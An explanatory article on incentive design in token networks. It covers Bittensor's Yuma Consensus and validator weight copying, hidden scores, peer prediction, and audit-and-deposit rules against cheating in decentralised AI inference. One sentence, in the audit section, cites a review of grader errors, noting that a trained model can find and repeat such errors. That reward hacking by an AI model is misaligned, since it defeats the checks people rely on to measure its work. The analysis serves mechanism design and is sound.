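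Some services need more capacity than others before a network can sell them. A storage customer needs only a few reliable providers, so Filecoin could have started looking for paying customers when it had a tiny fraction of its disks. A company that tracks parcels needs coverage wherever the parcels go, so Helium has a better case for building before it sells. Even so, a wireless network could start with one city and hold back coverage rewards elsewhere until local customers were paying. If a thousand hotspots were enough to cover the city, they would cost about 400,000 dollars. This approach would rule out customers who need national coverage from the start, but it would put far less of the hotspot owners' money at risk.

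A schedule that shifts rewards from capacity to payments also needs a rule for what happens if customers don't come. Filecoin cuts the providers' share on set dates but raises the orchestrators' share only when payments meet targets. If payments miss every target after the first rise, providers will end up with 50 per cent of the rewards and orchestrators with 10, while the network destroys the other 40. Providers would then receive 47 per cent fewer tokens than at the launch of Solstice, with no customers to make up the difference. Waiting for payments before cutting the providers' share would avoid this, but a network that never found customers would keep paying for unused storage indefinitely.

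## Paying validators to score other people's work

Software can check whether a disk still holds a file, but not whether an answer is helpful or a picture is good. A token network that sells answers or pictures therefore has to pay people, called validators, to judge them. The validators' scores become a proxy for quality, and the network needs a second proxy to decide which validators to pay. Bittensor, a network of markets for AI services, for example, pays validators largely for agreeing with one another.

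Each market, called a subnet, covers one service, such as answering prompts or storing data. Miners supply the service, and validators test and score them. Holders of the network's token, TAO, can delegate their stake to a validator in return for a share of its income. The validator keeps a commission, 18 per cent by default. Its scores count in proportion to all the stake behind it.

### From scores to payments

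The payment rule, set out in Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus*, typically runs every 72 minutes. It has six steps.

1. Each validator $i$ divides a total weight of 1 among the miners. Its weight on miner $j$ is $W_{ij}$.
2. For each miner, the software finds the highest weight that validators with at least half the stake support. This consensus weight is a stake-weighted median.
3. The software cuts any weight above the consensus down to it and leaves lower weights alone. Call the clipped weight $\hat W_{ij}$.
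4. The software multiplies each clipped weight by the validator's stake, $S_i$, and adds up the results for each miner. Miners share their pay in proportion to these totals, $R_j$.
5. Each validator receives a *bond* with each miner, equal to the share of $R_j$ that it contributed. The software smooths bonds over time by mixing 10 per cent of the new value with 90 per cent of the old one.
6. Validators receive *dividends*. The software multiplies a validator's bond with each miner by that miner's share of miners' pay, then adds up the results.

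Subnets can soften step 5 so that weight above the consensus still earns some bond, but by default it earns none. If scores stay the same long enough for the bonds to settle, the miners' totals cancel out and the dividend share becomes

$$D_i = \sum_j \frac{S_i\hat W_{ij}}{R_j}\cdot\frac{R_j}{\sum_m R_m} = \frac{S_i T_i}{\sum_k S_k T_k}$$

where $T_i$ is the total weight that validator $i$ has left after clipping. Bittensor calls this *validator trust*. A validator's pay therefore depends on its stake and on how far its scores agree with the consensus. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the scores were right.

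Suppose three validators score two miners.

| Validator | Stake | Weights on miners 1 and 2 | After clipping | Trust | Share of dividends | Dividends per unit of stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.3 | 0.9 | 38.7% | 0.97 |
| B | 30% | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 | 1.0 | 32.3% | 1.08 |
| C | 30% | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.4 | 0.9 | 29.0% | 0.97 |

Only A supports a weight of 0.7 for miner 1, and A has less than half the stake. A and B together hold 70 per cent of the stake and both support at least 0.6, so the consensus is 0.6. The same reasoning gives 0.4 for miner 2. The miners' totals are 0.57 and 0.36, so miner 1 receives 61 per cent of miners' pay and miner 2 39 per cent.

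Clipping is meant to stop validators from favouring their own miners. Suppose A and B each give miner 1 a weight of 0.7 and miner 2 a weight of 0.3, while C secretly owns miner 2 and gives it a weight of 1. The software cuts C's weight for miner 2 to 0.3. Miner 2's share of miners' pay still rises from 30 to 38 per cent, because C gave miner 1 nothing, but C's share of dividends falls from 30 to 11 per cent. If miners and validators receive equal amounts in total, C would have earned more by scoring honestly.

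A larger group can defeat this protection. In Bittensor's simulations, where honest validators' scores varied widely, a group with 40 per cent of the stake that also supplied 30 per cent of the useful work could gain a majority over time. A biased score is easier to hide when honest validators disagree more with each other.

### Why copying can pay more than testing

Even if A's scores in the table are exactly right, A earns the same rate as C, whose scores are too low for one miner and too high for the other. B earns 11 per cent more per unit of stake than either. If B can see the other scores before submitting its own, it doesn't need to test anything. Any report between A's and C's would give B full trust, because B's stake would determine the median.

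Accurate scoring does pay if the validators who hold most of the stake score accurately. If B had tested the miners carefully and agreed with A, both would have had a trust of 1 and C would have had 0.8. Agreement is then a reasonable proxy for accuracy, but a validator can still agree with careful validators without testing the miners carefully. Bittensor describes the rule as rewarding evaluations that "predict the eventual convergence of other validators' evaluations".

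According to Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, many large validators used to wait for other validators' scores, calculate the stake-weighted median for each miner and submit that. They earned more per token than any single honest validator, because an honest validator sometimes disagrees with the rest. They also saved the cost of testing miners' work.

If copiers with more than half the stake all repeat the last consensus, the consensus can't change. Honest validators who discover that a miner has improved don't have enough stake to raise its score, and the software clips the extra weight they give it. Bond smoothing is supposed to reward validators who spot a promising miner early, but under the default setting they earn nothing for it until validators with half the stake agree.

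Opentensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from the foundation behind the network, models this as a repeated game. In each round, a validator decides whether to pay to test the miners and what weights to report, aiming to maximise its dividends over time minus the cost of testing. Opentensor proves that, if miners' pay is fixed, raising a weight never reduces that round's dividend, and any weight above the consensus is wasted. The best report for a single round is therefore the consensus, or the validator's best forecast of it.

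### Hiding scores until a deadline

Opentensor's main remedy is to hide scores until it is too late to copy them. Each validator first submits a *hash*, a short code calculated from its scores that nobody can use to recover them. After a deadline, the validator publishes its scores, and the software checks that they produce the same hash. If they don't, or if they arrive late, the validator's previous scores remain in effect.

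The validator adds a random number to its scores before calculating the hash. Without that number, the same scores would always produce the same hash, so a copier could keep a list of old hashes and recognise repeated scores. Bittensor now encrypts the scores instead, and they become readable automatically after a set number of rounds.

A copier can still use older scores, so Opentensor tested how this would affect its dividends. It used about two days of real scores from 30 subnets in May 2024 and added an artificial validator, with 5 per cent of the stake, that always repeated the latest visible consensus. Opentensor hid scores for up to 19 rounds, or 22.8 hours, and compared the artificial validator's dividends per unit of stake with those of the median validator.

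| Hiding time needed for the copier to earn less than the median | Subnets |
|---|---|
| 1.2 hours | 5 |
| 3.6 to 10.8 hours | 9 |
| 13.2 to 22.8 hours | 6 |
| More than 22.8 hours, if any | 10 |

The copier's relative income stayed above 0.82 in all 30 subnets. A validator who stops validating and delegates to an honest one keeps 82 per cent of the dividends after the standard commission, so copying earns more than delegating above that level. Opentensor therefore expected copiers to survive.

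It also expected delegators to leave any copier that earned less than the median. That is less certain, because validators set their own commission and a copier, with its lower costs, can charge less. On five subnets, the copier's relative income fell only to about 0.95. If it charged 12 per cent commission, its delegators would keep 0.95 × 0.88, or 0.836, compared with 0.82 from a median validator charging 18 per cent, so delegators who looked only at returns would choose the copier.

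The simulation may also understate how profitable copying was. Some of the real validators were probably copying already, so the median included copiers' income as well as honest validators'. And the comparison leaves out the cost of testing. At a relative income of 0.95, copying is more profitable for any validator that would spend more than 5 per cent of its dividends on tests.

### When rankings barely change

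Hiding scores deters copying only if old scores become inaccurate. Opentensor proves that copying loses in an extreme case where a coin toss decides the miners' performance in every round, so the last round's scores don't help predict performance in this one, but real miners' performance changes more slowly.

Suppose that an out-of-date report costs a validator 10 tokens in dividends and testing the miners costs 4 tokens a round. If the ranking has a 5 per cent chance of changing in each round and never changes back, scores that are ten rounds (12 hours) old are wrong about 40 per cent of the time. A validator that copies them loses about 4 tokens a round on average, so hiding scores for 12 hours is just enough to make testing worthwhile. If the chance of a change is only 0.1 per cent, the network would have to hide scores for more than 25 days.

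Long delays hurt new miners, because their scores count only after validators reveal them. Two subnets in the simulation needed to hide scores for 22.8 hours, but protected new miners from removal for only about 17 hours. A good new miner could therefore be removed before any good score counted. Opentensor advised subnet owners to extend the protection by the length of the delay.

A companion paper, Opentensor's *Amplifying the Weight-copying Penalty in Bittensor* (2024), tried to make shorter delays work by adjusting how quickly bonds change for each miner. In a small simulation, one miner's score jumped sharply and a copier followed five rounds later. The adjustment cut the copier's share of dividends at that point by about a quarter, from 0.71 to 0.53 per cent. When the jump was a fifth as large, the adjustment cut the share by only about 6 per cent, and from the eighth round it helped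 the copier. On real data from eight subnets, it shortened the delay needed, in one case from 15 rounds to 7. The paper left out subnets where neither remedy was enough.

Bittensor accepts that "nothing can prevent weight copying" if rankings are too static, even when scores are hidden. Copying does less immediate harm when rankings are static, because the old scores are still right. The risk is that no validator will be checking when a miner's service gets worse.

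Bittensor advises subnet owners to demand continuous improvement from miners, partly so that old scores go out of date. This suits a contest to build better AI models, but it suits a storage service less well because customers want miners to perform consistently. An owner who kept changing the task to catch validators who copy each other's scores would be designing the service around the scoring rule.

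### Peer prediction

Some services, such as writing summaries, never produce a result that shows which validators scored them correctly. For these, Opentensor suggests *peer prediction*, which pays validators according to how their scores relate to each other. The simplest version requires everyone to know in advance how likely each combination of scores is, which is unrealistic for a new AI service. Another version avoids this requirement by comparing scores across several tasks.

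In that version, two validators score some of the same work and some different work. For each shared task, the payment is

$$S(r_1, r_2) - S(r_1', r_2')$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are their reports on the shared task, and $r_1'$ and $r_2'$ are reports that each made on a different task. In the simplest case, $S$ is 1 if two reports match and 0 if they don't. Validators therefore earn money for agreeing about the same work more often than they agree by chance about unrelated work.

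Suppose that half of all answers are good, and that a validator who tests an answer judges it correctly 80 per cent of the time. Two validators who test independently will give the same verdict 68 per cent of the time when they judge the same answer, and 50 per cent of the time when they judge unrelated answers. The table compares their average payment with the average payment for several kinds of cheating, assuming that half of all answers are long and that length is unrelated to quality.

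| What the validators do | Payment for plain agreement | Payment under peer prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Both test the answers | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| Both always report "good" | 1 | 0 |
| One tests, one guesses at random | 0.50 | 0 |
| One copies the other | 1 | 0.50 |
| Both call long answers good | 1 | 0.50 |

Peer prediction removes the reward for giving the same score every time, but a validator who copies others' scores still earns more than an honest one. A network using peer prediction would therefore still need to hide scores until everyone has submitted them.

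Hiding scores doesn't stop validators from sharing a shortcut, such as judging answers only by length. Under peer prediction, a validator earns nothing unless the others use the same method, whether that is testing the answers or looking at their length. Judging by length takes less work and produces more agreement.

Opentensor didn't simulate peer prediction. It also pointed out that Bittensor differs from the settings in which researchers had studied the method, because the same validators meet repeatedly and divide a fixed reward, which was worth millions of dollars a month. The paper mentions random tests with known answers as a possible future addition, which would at least provide some evidence beyond the validators' own reports.

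### Who decides the consensus

A stake-weighted median protects a market only if honest people hold most of the stake. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) examined 6,664,830 daily records from 64 subnets, covering March 2023 to 12 February 2025. Lui and Sun both work for FLock.io, another decentralised AI company, so they have a commercial interest in how Bittensor compares with alternatives.

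In the median subnet, the richest 1 per cent of wallets held 90 per cent of the stake. In more than half of subnets, fewer than 1 per cent of wallets could together form a majority. These percentages slightly overstate how concentrated control was, because most wallets belonged to miners, who don't need a large stake to work. Among validators alone, the richest 1 per cent held 66 per cent in the median subnet.

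Another of the study's measures, the sum of the squared stake shares, had a median of about 0.09. Eleven equal holders would produce the same figure, and six of them would have a majority. The number of independent decision-makers could be smaller if one person controlled several wallets. But much of a validator's stake may belong to delegators, who can move it if they notice the validator cheating.

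Lui and Sun also calculated how rewards correlated with stake and with a measure they call performance.

| Correlation | Validators | Miners |
|---|---|---|
| Stake and reward | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| Stake and performance | 0.45 to 0.65 | About 0 |
| Performance and reward | About 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.30 |

They conclude that stake drives rewards and that Bittensor pays too little for quality. The figures for validators don't establish this. The rule multiplies trust by stake, so if every validator did equally good work, the correlation between stake and reward would be close to 1. Rounding also hurt small validators, some of whom received no bonds for their scores. According to the *Yuma Consensus 3 (YC3) Migration Guide*, a newer version that subnets can adopt fixes this.

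A more serious problem is that the performance measure tracks agreement among validators, not quality. For validators, it is validator trust, which measures how closely they agree with the consensus. For miners, it is the share of their weight that remains after clipping, which measures how closely validators agree about them. If every validator gives a bad miner the same tiny weight, none of it exceeds the consensus, so none is clipped, and the miner gets a perfect performance score but almost no pay. We should therefore expect a weak correlation between this measure and miners' rewards even if validators judged quality perfectly.

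The correlation between miners' stake and their rewards is harder to explain, because the payment rule does not use a miner's own stake. Lui and Sun think that stake drives earnings, but earnings could just as well drive stake, since a miner who earns well and keeps the tokens staked builds up a larger stake. Only an intervention, such as adding stake to randomly chosen miners, could distinguish between the two explanations.

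The same problems affect the remedies in the study. One pays miners partly for performance, which would reward them for being uncontroversial. Another caps the stake counted for each wallet at the 88th percentile. In historical data, this raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1 or 2 per cent to about 20 per cent. But a large holder could get round the cap by splitting its tokens among many wallets, just as airdrop farmers get round a limit per account.

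### Choosing between subnets

Lui and Sun's data end the day before a major redesign. Until then, the 64 largest validators also voted on how to divide new TAO among the subnets. The redesign replaced their vote with a valuation based on where token holders put their stake. Since July 2026, according to *The V431 Upgrade* (Arbos, 2026), the network has divided new TAO among subnets in proportion to the average recent price of each subnet's token.

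One advantage of validators' votes over prices was that a validator could act on evidence of cheating. If a subnet's scoring procedure is flawed, honest validators who follow it will all agree on the wrong winners, and neither clipping nor hidden scores will reveal the mistake. Crucible Labs, a validator, explained in *Dealing with Subnet Exploits* that it would remove its weight from a subnet if somebody provided good evidence of an exploit and the subnet's owner dismissed it. It would leave its weight in place if the owner paused registration, which stopped all payments, and fixed the flaw.

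A proposal called Root Reborn reopened the question in June 2026. People can stake TAO on Bittensor's central "root" network and earn a share of every subnet's new tokens. The network used to sell those tokens for TAO immediately. Under the proposal, validators would instead decide which subnets' tokens to hold for their delegators. Their choices would affect emissions indirectly, because buying a subnet's token raises its price, and a higher price brings that subnet more new TAO.

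Bittensor's *Root Reborn* (2026) reports that root held 5.4 million TAO in July, nearly half of all TAO in existence, and earned about 983 TAO ($185,000) a day. A validator with a tenth of that stake would have directed about $18,500 a day.

Bittensor argued that validators knew the subnets best and should be paid to use that knowledge. Delegators could compare validators by how much TAO they had earned, so a skilled newcomer could win stake from a large incumbent. Const, who made the proposal, also stressed that only the earnings were at risk, not the original stake, according to TAO Daily's *Const Explains Root Reborn*.

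The most detailed objections came from Yuma Group, a validator with more than 800,000 TAO staked. (It shares its name with the consensus rule.) TAO Daily's *Yuma Weighs In on Root Reborn's Design* summarises them. A validator that owned a subnet's tokens could direct its delegators' money into that subnet, and subnet operators could secretly pay validators to buy their tokens. Other validators could copy whoever had the best returns and charge lower fees, until nobody could afford to do the research. Yuma preferred a voluntary scheme in which delegators chose subnets themselves.

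Yuma was one of the incumbents that the proposal was meant to expose to competition, but its objections don't depend on its motives. Investment returns are better evidence of judgement than agreement with other validators, because they come partly from outside the group. But returns don't reveal secret payments, and a validator can raise the price of what it already holds by buying heavily. Bittensor reduced the second problem by valuing each fund at what its holdings would fetch if sold.

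Bittensor launched the scheme in July with validators' choices switched off, so earnings accumulated in the subnets that paid them. In August it announced that validators could set weights, with a limit of one sixteenth of a fund for any subnet. The next design dropped the weights. According to Bittensor's current guide, *Root Reborn*, validators will instead trade one holding for another, within limits on price, daily turnover and concentration. The guide lists trading as available on a test network but not yet on the main one.

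The limits restrict the damage a self-interested validator can do in a day but don't remove the conflict of interest. Copying also remains possible because holdings and trades are public. Bittensor said it dropped the weights because direct trading made them redundant, so the change shouldn't be read as an admission that Yuma was right.

### Paying validators without measuring agreement

Since October 2026 subnet owners have been able to choose how to divide rewards, with at most half going to validators and at least a third to miners, according to Bittensor's *Network upgrades, in order*. Cutting validators' pay leaves more for the people who do the work, but it weakens the penalty for biased scores. In Bittensor's simulations, honest participants with 60 per cent of the stake had to supply 73 per cent of the useful work to keep their share if validators received half the rewards, and 82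 per cent if validators received nothing.

A more radical option, called Null Consensus, would stop paying for agreement. On subnets that chose it, validators would earn dividends in proportion to their stake, whatever they reported, and the validator with the most stake would set all the miners' pay. It was still upcoming in late November, when Bittensor listed a procedure for testing it before approval on the main network.

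Under this rule, validators would earn nothing extra for copying or testing. Dividends would work like the fixed wage in Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, which makes sense only if people do some of the work without a bonus. The leading validator would have one reason to do the work well, since delegators could move their stake elsewhere.

In the example with three validators, A, with 40 per cent of the stake, would set the miners' pay alone. If A scored honestly and correctly, miner 1 would receive the 70 per cent it deserved instead of 61. If A secretly owned miner 2, it could give that miner all the pay, and no consensus would clip the score.

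## Setting audits and deposits so that cheating does not pay

A validator who sends all the pay to its own miner, or a miner who skips the work, is taking very little risk if nobody checks. A network can change that by auditing some of the work and taking money from anyone it catches cheating. The arithmetic comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, analysed the chance of conviction and the size of the punishment as policy choices. For somebody who cares only about average profit, cheating doesn't pay if

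$$\text{chance of getting caught} \times \text{penalty} \ \ge\ \text{gain}$$

If someone gains 1 dollar by cheating and inspectors catch it one time in a hundred, the penalty has to be at least 100 dollars. Rare audits can therefore be enough if the cheater has something to lose. A network can't easily collect a fine from an anonymous stranger, so it needs to take a deposit beforehand.

### Unpaid earnings as the deposit

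Most networks require a stake, which excludes people without capital. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) instead proposes holding back pay that workers have already earned. Its Open Inference Market would let people with idle graphics cards run AI models for customers. A worker could save money by running a smaller model than the customer paid for.

Each payment waits for a fixed period before the worker receives it. The worker delivers the answer and the network logs a signed receipt. Only then does a newly published random number decide whether an auditor will repeat the job, so the worker can't know which jobs to do properly. A worker caught cheating loses all its unpaid earnings and any joining deposit, and the network suspends the account. Cheating doesn't pay if, for every job,

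$$p\,d\,(B+E) \ge g$$

- $p$ is the chance that an auditor repeats the job.
- $d$ is the chance that an audit detects cheating.
- $B$ is the joining deposit.
- $E$ is the worker's unpaid earnings at that point.
- $g$ is what the worker gains by cheating on the job.

The condition follows from the average profit on one dishonest job. The worker gains $g$ for certain and loses $B+E$ with probability $pd$, so the average profit is $g - pd(B+E)$. If this is never positive, the average profit from cheating on many jobs can't be positive either, because it is a sum of such terms.

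Suppose a worker does 2,000 jobs a day and the network holds payments for seven days, so the worker has 14,000 payments at risk. Suppose also that there is no joining deposit, audits detect 90 per cent of cheating, and cheating on a job gains the worker the full value of the payment, which is a deliberately pessimistic assumption. The minimum audit rate is then $1/(0.9 \times 14{,}000)$, or about 0.008 per cent of jobs. Lin and Zhang double this for safety, which gives about 0.32 repeats per worker per day, or roughly one every three days.

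| Jobs a day | Payments at risk | Minimum audit rate | Repeats a day, with safety factor of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,400 | 0.079% | 0.32 |
| 2,000 | 14,000 | 0.0079% | 0.32 |
| 20,000 | 140,000 | 0.00079% | 0.32 |

A busier worker has proportionally more to lose, so the number of repeats stays the same. The network can also pay sooner if it audits more. At one audit per thousand jobs, a hold of about half a day would be enough for the worker with 2,000 jobs.

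### Why new accounts don't help

A suspended worker can return under a new name, but the new account has no unpaid earnings to lose, so the formula requires heavy auditing at first. With the safety factor, an auditor repeats both of the first two jobs, the tenth job about 22 per cent of the time, and the hundredth about 2 per cent of the time. The account also needs a joining deposit of about a ninth of one payment, because auditors miss a tenth of cheating even when they check every job. By the time the account has a full week's earnings at risk, auditors will have repeated about 21 of its jobs. The returning cheat has lost the old account's earnings and is no better placed to cheat with the new one.

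Splitting one machine's work among ten accounts doesn't make cheating profitable either, but the network has to repeat more work because each account needs its own 0.32 repeats a day.

### False accusations against detections

Auditors can also accuse honest workers. The same model can give slightly different results on different hardware, so a repeated job may not match the original even if nobody cheated. Let $f$ be the chance that an audit of an honest job reports cheating, $r$ the payment per job, and $\gamma$ the gain from cheating as a share of that payment. An honest worker then loses $pfE$ per job on average. If honest workers will tolerate losing at most a share $\varepsilon$ of their income, and there is no joining deposit, the audit rate must satisfy

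$$\frac{\gamma r}{dE} \ \le\ p\ \le\ \frac{\varepsilon r}{fE}$$

The lower limit deters cheats and the upper limit keeps honest workers. Both are inversely proportional to $E$, so $E$ cancels, and a workable audit rate exists only if

$$\frac{f}{d} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma}$$

This is Lin and Zhang's central result. In their example, honest workers tolerate losing up to 1 per cent of their income, $\gamma$ is 1 and $d$ is 0.9, so $f$ can be at most 0.9 per cent. A false-accusation rate of 1 per cent is too high because, even at the lowest audit rate that deters cheating, honest workers would lose $0.01/0.9$, or 1.11 per cent, of their income. A longer hold wouldn't help, because it would allow fewer audits but make each false accusation cost proportionally more.

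| False-accusation rate | Honest worker's loss at the minimum audit rate | Loss with safety factor of two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 0.22% |
| 0.45% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 0.9% | 1% | 2% |
| 1% | 1.11% | 2.22% |

The safety factor therefore halves the acceptable false-accusation rate to 0.45 per cent. The averages also don't show how large each loss is. At a false-accusation rate of 1 per cent with the safety factor, an honest worker would lose a whole week's pay about once every 315 days, and might leave the network after the first loss.

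As with Sybil detection, a larger share of accusations are false when cheating is rare. If workers cheat on one job in a thousand and the false-accusation rate is 0.1 per cent, about half of all accusations will be against honest workers. Lin and Zhang recommend appeals, human review and letting auditors abstain when a difference is unclear.

An operator can measure the false accusation rate $f$ by auditing work it knows to be honest. If about 330 such audits produce no false accusations, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that $f$ is below 0.9 per cent. Lin and Zhang sent 16 repeatable requests to BeeNet, an existing network with a seven-day hold, and the outputs matched word for word within each of the two models they tried. They accept that 16 requests are too few to estimate $f$, and every request ran on the same type of graphics card.

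Their deterrence condition also assumes that honest workers are never falsely accused. Since honest workers do run that risk, $d$ should be $d - f$. The correction is tiny in their example, but it matters when the auditor is poor, because an auditor who accuses honest and dishonest workers equally often gives nobody a reason to be honest.

An average detection rate can also mislead. If an audit always catches nine methods of cheating but never the tenth, a worker who finds the tenth faces a detection rate of zero. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of grader errors in AI training, similarly concludes that the harm from an error depends less on how common it is than on whether the trained model can find and repeat it. The safest value for $d$ is the detection rate for the method auditors are least likely to catch.

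### Random tests with known answers

A network doesn't need to repeat a job if it already has the answer. *Looking for Attention* (Lee, 2025) applies this idea to optimistic rollups, which process transactions away from a main blockchain and post a short summary of the results to it. The main chain accepts the summary unless a validator objects. If fraud is rare, validators can save money by not checking.

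In Lee's design, the main chain occasionally picks a validator at random and asks for two values that combine to give the summary. Software can check the reply at once, but to produce it the validator has to process the transactions or get the answer from somebody who has. Checking is worthwhile for the validator if the cost per round is no more than the chance of a test multiplied by the penalty for failing it. The penalty therefore has to double if tests become half as frequent.

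Suppose checking costs 600 dollars a month, or about 14 cents per ten-minute round, and failing a test costs 498 dollars. Each validator then needs a test about every 25 days, since an idle validator would save 498 dollars in that time. (Lee gives 74.7 days, but this is an arithmetic slip.)

*Quantum-Resilient Decentralized AI Economies* (Barbaccia, Vhaduri and Dibbo, 2026) suggests hiding questions with known answers among customers' requests to AI services. Its formula for the minimum deposit divides the net gain from cheating by the chance of detection multiplied by the share of the deposit forfeited. If cheating saves 0.6 cents but costs the cheat 0.2 cents through lower quality scores, and one act of cheating in a thousand is detected and forfeits the whole deposit, the deposit has to be at least 4 dollars. The formula assumes that nobody successfully challenges honest work, so it leaves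 out false accusations.

Networks can also use known answers to help set validators' pay. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, compare two schemes in which a trusted expert checks a random share of the scores. Both schemes reward scorers for agreeing with the expert on checked items. On unchecked items, one pays a fixed amount and the other uses peer prediction. Gao et al. prove that the fixed-payment scheme makes honest effort the best choice whatever other scorers do, and that it needs no more expert checks than any of the peer-prediction methods they examined.

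The earlier example, in which validators could either test answers with 80 per cent accuracy or judge them by length, shows why. Suppose experts are always right, and careful testing costs 0.03 in the same units as the payments. After subtracting chance agreement, a careful validator earns 0.3 on each item that an expert checks, while one who judges by length earns nothing. If pay for the other items is fixed, experts need to check only 10 per cent of items to make careful testing worthwhile. With peer prediction, a validator who tests carefully while everybody else judges by length earns 0.5 less than the others on each unchecked item, so experts would have to check 66 per cent.

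### Staked deposits that shrink

A stake taken in advance puts a new worker's money at risk from the first job. But many networks take only part of the stake for each offence, and *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) analyses the problem this creates. Suppose auditors check 1 per cent of jobs and always detect cheating, and each detection costs the worker 20 per cent of its remaining stake. A stake of 500 times the gain from one cheat appears to be enough, because the expected loss then equals the gain ($0.01 \times 0.2 \times 500 = 1$).

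On average, the worker cheats 100 times before each detection and gains 100 units. The worker loses 100 units to the first penalty but only 80 to the second and 64 to the third, so continued cheating becomes profitable. The stake needed to prevent this depends on how long the worker expects to stay. It has to be only 3.8 per cent larger if the chance of staying for another round is 95 per cent, but about three times as large if the chance is 99.9 per cent.

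Taking the whole stake at the first offence fixes this, but an honest worker could lose it all to one false accusation. Lin and Zhang's design also takes everything a worker has at stake, though for an established worker that is mainly a week's pay. Shang and colleagues instead propose auditing suspicious workers more often, increasing penalties for workers with a bad record, and keeping stakes at risk for a time after a worker asks to withdraw. In simulations with deliberately weak initial penalties, these measures cut the profits from cheating by 31 to 54 per cent.

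*EigenAI* (2026) describes "light audits" that can't result in a loss of stake, alongside formal challenges that can. By the deterrence rule, a light audit discourages cheating only if a bad result can lead to a challenge or some other loss.

### Checks that look like ordinary jobs

*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the same computers to answer customers and to check other computers' answers. Both kinds of job arrive in the same format, so a computer can't distinguish them and do only one kind properly. Checking also costs less than answering, because a language model normally generates an answer one token at a time, while a checker can process the finished answer all at once. Wang and colleagues put the cost of a check at about 1 per cent of the cost of producing the answer.

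At that price, a network could check every job. In the earlier example, it would need to hold only slightly more than one payment per worker instead of 14,000. The limit on the false-accusation rate would be the same, but each mistake would cost an honest worker about one payment instead of a week's pay. In tests of four cheating methods, the design detected at least 99.8 per cent of cheating, although the researchers chose the methods.

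### When the assumptions fail

The deterrence rule assumes that workers care only about average profit. In the example with 2,000 jobs a day and a safety factor of two, a worker who cheated on every job for a day would have about a 75 per cent chance of avoiding detection. A worker who likes gambling or ignores small risks might accept those odds. Frequent audits with small penalties would deter such workers better than rare audits with large penalties. The rule also counts only the savings on computing. A worker who can sell customers' private prompts may gain far more than the payment for one job.

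**Collusion.** Auditors may protect a cheat. In *Proof of Sampling*, Zhang and Wang (2024) have a second randomly chosen server repeat some jobs, and the minimum rate is

$$p > \frac{C}{(1-k)(R+S)}$$

where $C$ is the cost of running the model, $R$ the reward, $S$ the penalty and $k$ the share of servers that collude. If the cost is 1 cent, the reward 2 cents and the penalty 10 dollars, the network must repeat 0.1 per cent of jobs when nobody colludes, 0.2 per cent when half the servers do and 1 per cent when nine tenths do. This works only if cheats can't steer their jobs towards accomplices. *Flow* (2019) has each checker draw its own assignments secretly and independently, so that honest checkers are just as likely to examine the parts that accomplices have agreed to ignore.

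**Slow verdicts.** Lin and Zhang require a verdict before the network releases the payment, but that may be too late. Their proof assumes a worker is caught at the moment of the dishonest job, whereas a real worker can keep cheating until the verdict arrives and still lose its earnings only once. In the example with the safety factor, an established worker who cheats on every job completes an average of 7,000 before an audit detects one. If the verdict takes more than three and a half days, the worker will cheat on over 7,000 more, and its total gain will exceed the 14,000 payments at risk. This again assumes that cheating gains the full payment. If it gains only a quarter, cheating is unprofitable even with a seven-day delay.

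**Falling token prices.** Suppose cheating saves electricity worth a quarter of a payment, and the token then loses 90 per cent of its value. The electricity saved is worth the same, but the unpaid earnings are worth a tenth as much. The minimum audit rate rises from 0.002 to 0.02 per cent, above the 0.016 per cent that the network set with its safety factor, so cheating would pay. Helium's token fell at least that far. A network could hold deposits in dollars, or raise the audit rate automatically as the price falls, if it has a price source that cheats can't manipulate. BeeNet avoids market prices by paying in credits that workers can't trade, but losing them deters cheating only if workers have something to spend them on.

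### Audits enforce the rule as written

Audits and deposits can make it unprofitable to break a rule, but they can't fix a rule that misses the goal. An audit in the Open Inference Market shows that a worker ran the right model, but not that anyone needed the answer. Even a perfect test of Helium's hotspots would not have brought in customers, and Filecoin's proofs worked as well on filler as on useful data.

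Suppose a network adds 50 cents in new tokens to what a worker receives for each job, and a worker uses a second account to buy its own service. The worker pays 1 dollar as the customer, receives 70 cents of it back, and spends 10 cents on electricity. The new tokens turn this 40-cent loss into a 10-cent profit, on an answer that nobody reads. The worker would pass every audit, because it did run the model, so larger deposits and more frequent audits wouldn't help. The network would have to reduce the new tokens to less than 40 cents a job, or pay them for something other than completed jobs.
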